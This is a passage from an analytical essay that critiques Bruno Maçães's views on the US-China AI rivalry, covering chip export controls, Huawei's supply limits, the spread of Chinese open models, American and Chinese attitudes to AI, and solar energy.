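Maçães doesn't apply his argument to export controls, where it works against him. If good engineers get more out of every chip, China loses more with each chip that Washington withholds. He concludes instead that a country with so much hidden engineering talent might also be close to breakthroughs in making chips, though he adds that no one knows. But a small team can test a new algorithm within days, whereas the lithography machines he described in 2022 depend on thousands of specialised suppliers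 and decades of practice. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype that produced extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip. The government's target for a working chip was 2028.

### Whether the controls slow China down

Defenders of the controls first point to how little computing power China can produce. The New York Times piece estimated that China would produce 1 to 3 percent as much as American companies would. DT Next's *Ceding leverage*, another opinion piece from the same newspaper, estimated that all the chips Huawei could make in 2025 would barely fill one of the most advanced data centres. In the summer of 2025, DeepSeek reportedly tried to train a new system on Chinese chips and failed.

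The figure of 1 to 3 percent refers to production, not to China's share of the computing power in use. Chinese companies also use Nvidia chips that they bought legally, rent in foreign data centres or get from smugglers. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that China had about 15 percent of the capacity of the AI supercomputers it had counted, against 75 percent for the United States. That five-to-one American lead is still large, but much smaller than the gap in production.

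The best-known critic of the controls is Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who would earn billions from their repeal. In May 2025 he said they had given Chinese companies "the spirit, the energy and the government support" to develop faster (Semafor, *Nvidia CEO says US chip export controls on China are a 'failure'*, 2025). He has also called China "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy in Biden's National Security Council, disputes this in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*.

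*Backfire* (2025), by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, looks at Huawei after 2019 and argues that sanctions meant to cripple the company failed, since it is still the world's largest maker of telecoms equipment and has gained market share since 2018. This is good evidence that Huawei is resilient, but weaker evidence about AI, because a mobile phone mast can work well with chips that are years behind the best, while a company training a leading model can't make do with them so easily.

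Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Chinese state media in 2025 that the company's chips were a generation behind American ones but that bundling several together could make up for it, according to Fortune (2025). Huawei does the same with whole systems, linking hundreds of chips to outperform a smaller Nvidia cluster. This uses far more electricity, which China has plenty of, but also more chips, which are in short supply there. Paul Triolo, an analyst whom Maçães quotes in *World Builders*, makes a similar argument on AI Proem. He thinks the question of whether China can catch up with Nvidia is too narrow, because the controls have pushed Chinese firms to improve the whole system, from memory and packaging to software.

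Much of this dispute depends on whether Huawei is short of customers or short of factories. Maçães and Lu Feng assume that it mainly lacks customers, in which case a ban on Nvidia's chips helps it. Asia Times argues instead that Chinese companies will buy every chip Huawei can make and buy American ones as well. If that is right, Nvidia's sales currently take nothing from Huawei and give China more computing power. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that Beijing has signalled it will make companies keep using Huawei's products and let foreign chips fill the gap, which would protect Huawei's revenue whatever Washington decides. It also notes that China's drive for self-sufficiency began long before the American controls.

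The evidence from 2025 mostly favours the view that Huawei was short of factories. In September Beijing barred large technology companies from buying Nvidia chips, which it would not have needed to do if they didn't want them, and in December Alibaba and Tencent were reportedly lobbying for access to the H200. *High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race* instead took the ban as a sign of faith in domestic chips. The controls on chipmaking tools keep Huawei short of factories. One can therefore accept Maçães's point about captive markets and still want to keep those controls, since extra demand is of little use to a manufacturer that can't expand.

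Chatham House is surely right that export controls alone won't stop China from developing advanced AI. The more careful defenders of controls claim only that they give the United States more time, and the value of that time depends on how the United States uses it. These defenders are closer to Maçães than he acknowledges, because he too wants Washington to concentrate on staying ahead.

### Whether Chinese models bring Chinese hardware

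Maçães thought DeepSeek's use of Huawei's Ascend chips for inference was a bigger threat to Nvidia than the cheap training that worried investors. He argued that if the world builds on Chinese models, the hardware and energy around them will probably be Chinese too.

The example was wrong, at least for DeepSeek's own service. The company wrote in March 2025 that it ran V3 and R1 entirely on Nvidia H800s. Huawei did offer the models on its own cloud, so some people were using DeepSeek on Ascend chips. But Reuters reported in February 2025 that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance had increased their orders for Nvidia's H20 to run DeepSeek, so the Chinese model's success at first raised demand for American chips.

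The main difficulty for Maçães's claim is the model's free release, which he admired. He pointed out that any company could use DeepSeek without sending its data to a particular country. For the same reason, it can use DeepSeek without buying a particular country's chips. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that American companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to customise and good. Their examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. This strongly supports his prediction that businesses would build on Chinese models, but not his prediction about hardware, since American companies can run these models on Nvidia chips at home.

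Software could still create the link he expected. Most AI programs rely on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips, and moving them to Huawei's equivalent takes work. If Chinese laboratories design their models for Huawei first, the models will run best on Huawei's chips, and Nvidia's customers will have to adapt them. DeepSeek has shown signs of moving in this direction. In August 2025 it said that V3.1 used a number format meant for the next generation of Chinese chips. After failing to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it reportedly kept using Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's for inference.

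Some models can now also be trained on Chinese chips. *High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race* cites DeepSeek-R1-Safe, a modified version of R1 trained on 1,000 Ascend chips, but modifying R1 took far less computing power than training a model from scratch. A better example is GLM-Image, an image generator that Zhipu released in January 2026 and said it had trained entirely on Huawei hardware. Supply is still the constraint. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chips in 2026, roughly double the year before, while Nvidia sells millions of faster ones.

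With so few chips to spare, Huawei has had little to export. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI system that would run on Huawei servers and use DeepSeek, the package Maçães had in mind, but withdrew the remarks within a day or so. Washington had warned the week before that using Ascend chips could violate its export controls (Lim, 2025), so American pressure may have mattered more than any weakness in the product. Huawei has also found a customer in Egypt, but the Washington Examiner's *America's sanctions are now China's Huawei sales pitch* estimates that the computing power equals only a few hundred of Nvidia's best chips.

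Beijing may not want its technology to spread without limit either. In October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft would require permission to deploy restricted models abroad, but it exempts technology already made public through open-source releases and promises simpler licences for future releases. So China could keep giving models away while deciding case by case which of its best systems may leave the country. If Beijing were counting on models to sell its chips, it would have some reason not to restrict foreign deployments, because those are the projects where a supplier can most easily provide both models and chips.

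The test of whether Maçães is right is which chips buyers choose in countries where Nvidia and Huawei can both deliver in quantity and neither Washington nor Beijing is threatening them. Download counts for Chinese models won't settle it. If companies there choose Huawei because Chinese models run better on its chips, the models are creating demand for Chinese hardware. If they run the same models on Nvidia chips, as American companies can, China will have given the world useful software, but Nvidia will have sold the hardware to run it. This test can't take place until Huawei has chips to spare, which depends largely on whether Chinese factories can do without the tools that Washington and its allies withhold.

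## Which society he thinks is better suited to AI

Besides chips, a country needs people and institutions willing to reorganise themselves around AI. Maçães has made the case for both the United States and China. In 2020 he credited Americans with a gift for living in invented worlds. In 2021 he credited China with the ability to move a whole society in one direction. In 2025 he said that nobody yet knew which country would win.

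### America and invented worlds

In *History Has Begun* (2020), Maçães denies that the United States is in decline. Blasco writes in *Bruno Maçães, History Has Begun* that Maçães sees the country as a great power still in its infancy, with a civilisation separate from Europe's. Maçães calls American politics virtualism.

Virtualism starts from a problem in liberal thought, which Maçães described in a 2020 City Journal podcast. A liberal society wants people to try different ways of life, but it can't let any one of them take over, because an experiment with theocracy, for example, would end all the others. If it keeps every experiment tame, people are free to be religious only if they never fully live by their religion, and he thinks this freedom is empty. Under virtualism, they can live out a belief or a fantasy completely, on the understanding that it stays a fiction and that they can leave.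 In a 2024 interview that Buteau quotes, he interprets the American constitution's checks and balances as a device to stop any one fiction from becoming all-powerful.

Days before the 2020 election, Maçães described a Biden victory as Americans switching off a show that had become too real. After a crowd stormed the Capitol two months later, he called the attack a "roleplaying coup" in City Journal. But people died, and Trump was back in office four years later, so Americans can't switch off the show as reliably as his theory requires.

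Maçães traces the American taste for fiction to the closing of the western frontier, after which Americans looked for new worlds first in Hollywood and later on the internet. In City Journal's *Virtual Reality or Chinese Dark Enlightenment*, a podcast from January 2022, he said this was why American business had embraced the metaverse, a shared virtual world that carries on when a user logs off, while Europeans were cynical about it. *Masters of the Metaverse* extends the idea to AI. A search engine finds what already exists, but someone using a language model can ask for the result they want and have it made. If AI is mainly a way to make worlds to order, Americans, who already treat life as a story, should be quick to use it, forgive its early mistakes and invest in what it might become.

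American investors have done the last of these. But the metaverse was the most direct test of the theory, and it failed. Meta, Facebook's parent company, lost more than $70 billion on its virtual reality division between late 2020 and the end of 2025, and few people wanted to spend their days in a headset. Language models have succeeded, but much of their value has come from writing software and proving theorems, where a convincing fiction is worthless because the program has to run and the proof has to be correct.

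Maçães's favourite example of virtualism is Westworld, a television series about a theme park where visitors live out Wild West adventures among lifelike androids. *Virtual Reality Reboots History*, a review of the book in The New Atlantis, objects that the series is a dystopia in which the park breaks down and guests are massacred. The reviewer's larger point is that fallible people with their own agendas would have to run any such world. Maçães later built his theory of God Mode on this fact. Virtualism promises every citizen a way out, whereas in *World Builders* the users take the constructed world for their only reality, which suits its builder. He has not explained how a society that depends on that way out would keep it open.

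### China and the common project

Around the time he published *Geopolitics for the End Time* (2021), his book on the pandemic, Maçães described a Chinese model whose three pillars were collectivism, pragmatism and technology. In the talks that Buteau collects, collectivism means that society acts together, and pragmatism means putting practice before theory. Maçães paraphrased Deng Xiaoping, who opened China's economy after 1978, as saying that the country has no theory and adapts to each new development. On technology, he said the regime "understands power as being fundamentally technological".

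He compared the regimes' responses to the virus in the 2020 City Journal podcast. Europe, he said, made its decisions by formula, as when President Macron announced that a lockdown would end once daily cases fell below 5,000. Americans turned the virus into a story and argued about what to call it. Beijing treated it first as a threat to national security and soon afterwards as a chance to shift global power in its favour. Maçães thought China was "moving faster".

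By January 2022 Maçães was comparing this kind of rule to enlightened despotism, the first form the Enlightenment took in Europe. He found the comparison more useful than calling China totalitarian. He told City Journal that anyone looking for the Enlightenment today would find it more easily in China than in the West. He did not mean this as simple praise, because if knowledge should rule and some people have more of it, those people may reshape society and treat everyone else as material. America, by contrast, lets people go their separate ways, which he thought dangerous but also "very liberating".

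In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma*, the writer Sebastian Mallaby suggests that the AI race may depend less on who builds the smartest model first than on which country puts AI to work across its economy. The case for China as an AI power is strongest if that is true. Factories took decades to gain much from electricity because owners had to redesign them around it, and AI may be similar. A government that can push power companies, provinces and manufacturers in the same direction might shorten the delay.

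The pandemic, though, ended up weakening the case for the model. American and German companies developed the most effective vaccines within a year. China kept its strict controls until December 2022 and then dropped them almost overnight, after protests, when many of its oldest citizens still hadn't had a booster. A society that acts together does well when it chooses the right policy, but few people are in a position to object when the policy is wrong, and the society is slow to show the pragmatism that Maçães admired.

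He also thought the Chinese did not want to come second in virtual worlds, as they had with the internet, but worried that the technology might entitle every citizen to a private reality. *Masters of the Metaverse* quotes the novelist Liu Cixin, who called virtual reality a "dead end of entertainment", and suggests that the party might still find uses for it, such as giving different groups access to different levels of a virtual world.

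This contrast with America is too simple. The Upheaval's *Beijing Eyes the Metaverse* describes how Baidu launched a virtual world and Chinese investors were very enthusiastic about the idea, although Chinese state television called the product a terrible experience. China is also one of the two largest markets for video games, and in 2021 its government limited minors to about three hours of online play a week. Ordinary Chinese people seem to like invented worlds as much as Americans do, and the doubts come from the party.

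### His position in 2025

On a panel in Delhi in 2025, Maçães said "we don't know yet" whether the United States or China will win, according to ThePrint, but he said the country that connects solar energy with AI will rule the world. The panel had discussed how coal and steam made Britain the leading power and how electricity and the factory did the same for the United States. Solar energy and AI would be the next such pair.

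He prefers solar to other sources because, as he put it in a 2024 podcast, fossil fuels are stocks of energy and sunlight is a flow. According to the review in Kritik Bakış, *World Builders* compares renewable energy to the internet, which is expensive to build but almost free to use. If so, a country with enough panels could run ever more AI at little extra cost. The comparison understates the cost of solar power, since panels wear out and data centres need batteries or another source of power to run at night.

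The pairs also simplify the history. American industry had overtaken Britain's by the end of the nineteenth century, but the United States replaced Britain as the leading power only after two world wars. Mastering the technology made this change possible but did not determine when or how it happened.

The same year, he told New Lines Magazine that technological leadership might move from the West to China, which would change "how the world has been for 500 or 600 years". That period is probably too long, since the historian Kenneth Pomeranz argued in *The Great Divergence* (2000) that the richest parts of China kept up with the richest parts of Europe until the late eighteenth century. On that dating, China would reverse about two centuries of Western leadership, which would still be an enormous change.

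Maçães changed his idea of what a leading country needs. In 2020 he admired the distance that Americans put between politics and reality, whereas the test he gave in Delhi is about solar panels, power lines and working machines. China does better on that test, whatever he thinks of its politics. The dates don't support the view that he switched from favouring America to favouring China, because he praised virtualism and said China was moving faster in the same 2020 podcast. Even in the book, he left open whether the American or the European view of politics was right.

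He also told the Delhi audience that India was a better candidate than Europe to join the two leaders. He was speaking to Indians and writing a book about India, so some of this may be courtesy. Europe is ahead in present technology, because it has ASML and the French company Mistral trains stronger models than any Indian laboratory. His claim is easier to defend as a forecast. An opinion piece in The Spectator Australia similarly predicts that America, China and India will dominate the world by 2060. *Latin America and Europe are bystanders in the US-China AI race* (Patrick, 2026) reports that Celso Amorim, an adviser to Brazil's president, described both regions that way in June 2026.

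### Sovereign power and decentralised power

*World Builders* predicts that AI will bring "a radical increase in the centrality of sovereign power", as quoted by Kritik Bakış. But in the year it came out, Maçães told the Network State Conference that power has to be decentralised. The audience would have liked to hear this, since a network state, as its chief promoter Balaji Srinivasan defines it, is an online community that raises money to buy territory and eventually wins diplomatic recognition. In their account, *Popups are the new startups*, the organisers look forward to a "code-based order" that would replace the old rules-based one.

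In November 2024 Maçães took his theory to Devcon, a conference for developers of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network. His keynote, *World Politics, World Building* (Macaes, 2024), named God Mode as the end goal of great powers. He had written about cryptocurrency as a possible basis for new kinds of government in October 2020, so he wasn't simply flattering his hosts. The two positions are compatible if he was predicting God Mode but hoping for these new kinds of government. In the keynote he said that the United States and China are already network states, but "controlled from outside the network", which suggests that he wants the people inside to control them.

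AI makes that harder than cryptocurrency does. Thousands of ordinary computers can maintain a shared ledger of payments that no single owner can rewrite, but training a leading model takes an enormous number of chips working closely together, which only a few companies and governments can afford. Maçães wrote that even fine-tuning might be too expensive for anyone except states and two or three technology giants. He was wrong, because small companies routinely fine-tune open-weight models, and a hobbyist can adapt a small one on a single good graphics card. People outside the great powers can therefore already change the models they use, though they can't yet build the best ones.

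In 2026, governments acted more as Maçães had forecast than as he had wished. The Spectator Australia reported that the White House now explicitly controls access to the most advanced American models. It also reported that the Chinese authorities blocked Meta's purchase of Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders that had moved to Singapore, without saying which law the deal broke, and that a consultant in Shanghai told Reuters that Beijing had drawn "a bright red line". In *The New Bipolar World of AI*, Tugendhat defines sovereignty as the ability to design, train and run foundational AI systems, and sees it concentrating in two countries. If Tugendhat is right, nearly every other state has already lost some of its sovereignty.

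### DeepSeek and the Chinese state

DeepSeek, Maçães's favourite Chinese success, also fits badly with his account of China. In the God Mode article, he wrote that the company had about 200 employees and followed Silicon Valley's supposed rules: hire young people, ignore their qualifications, look for raw intelligence and avoid fixed hierarchies. He added that Silicon Valley itself rarely follows them. No ministry had picked DeepSeek as a champion. It succeeded by following American ideals more closely than American companies do, and collectivism had little to do with it.

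A defender of the Chinese model could answer that the state laid the foundations for DeepSeek. Maçães noted that the whole research team had studied in China, mostly at state-funded universities. This is a fair point about education and infrastructure, but it is different from the argument about a society acting in unison. When officials did direct DeepSeek, the result was less encouraging. After its success in January 2025, they urged the company to train its next model on Huawei's chips, the Financial Times reported that August. The attempt failed, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. The directive made sense if Beijing cared more about independence from American suppliers than about having the best model soon, but it delayed the country's most promising laboratory.

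### The two countries in 2026

As Xi Jinping arrived in Washington in September 2026, the New York Times report *Na corrida da IA, EUA lideram em modelos* (Volz and Metz, 2026, in Portuguese translation) put the United States ahead in models and China ahead in infrastructure, state support and adoption. The strongest public models are all American. According to a Bloomberg headline from April, listed by the Hoover Institution, DeepSeek's long-awaited new model had failed to narrow the gap, though by July there were reports that Zhipu had come close.

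The American lead may also grow because AI now does part of the research at the leading laboratories. If better models produce better research, the country with the best models will improve them faster than its rivals. But Chinese laboratories use AI in their research too, so the gap will not necessarily widen.

Whether China leads in adoption depends on the measure. Its factories installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, compared with about 34,000 in the United States, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Most of these robots repeat fixed movements and don't use language models, but having so many gives China more places to use AI. By contrast, Microsoft estimated that about 28 percent of working-age Americans used generative AI in the second half of 2025, while about 16 percent did in China. As an American company, Microsoft has less data on the use of Chinese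 apps, so the true difference may be smaller.

Public attitudes are harder to reconcile with Maçães's view that Americans are the people most at home in virtual worlds, because many Americans distrust the AI that creates those worlds. Dreyer (2026), in *Whose AI Will Rule The World?*, asks why the Chinese seem more optimistic about AI than Americans do. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 percent of Chinese respondents thought products using AI did more good than harm, compared with 39 percent of Americans. Online surveys in China reach mostly educated city dwellers, and the Chinese press has little freedom to publish alarming stories about AI, but a gap of 44 points is too big for these factors to explain entirely.

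Some of them have begun to act on this distrust by opposing new data centres near their homes, often because they fear higher electricity bills or a strain on the water supply. Virtualism offers no good way to resolve such complaints, because nobody can switch off a nearby data centre and go back to another story. A company that meets resistance in one county can usually build in another, so for now the opposition mainly causes delays. Chinese residents have fewer ways to block such projects, so construction is faster but their objections are harder to hear.

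China's advantage is clearest in energy. It added about 277 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2024 and more than 300 in 2025, while the United States added about 50 in 2024 and a little over 40 in 2025, according to China's energy administration and the American solar industry's association. At typical Chinese output rates, the panels China added in 2024 alone would generate around 330 terawatt-hours a year. The International Energy Agency estimated that all American data centres used about 180 terawatt-hours in 2024. Prospect describes Beijing's dominance of clean energy technology as an escape from fossil fuels that brings a new kind of danger. Other countries that want to pass Maçães's test will mostly have to buy their panels from China.

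Yet neither country has connected solar energy with AI in the way he meant. The same agency estimates that in 2024 coal supplied nearly 70 percent of the electricity for Chinese data centres, and natural gas was the largest source for American ones. China has most of the solar panels, while America has most of the chips. For the next few years, America's shortage of panels looks easier to work around. A company that can't get solar power can burn gas, though this does some harm to the climate and its neighbours, while a Chinese laboratory that can't get Nvidia's best chips has to use slower ones.
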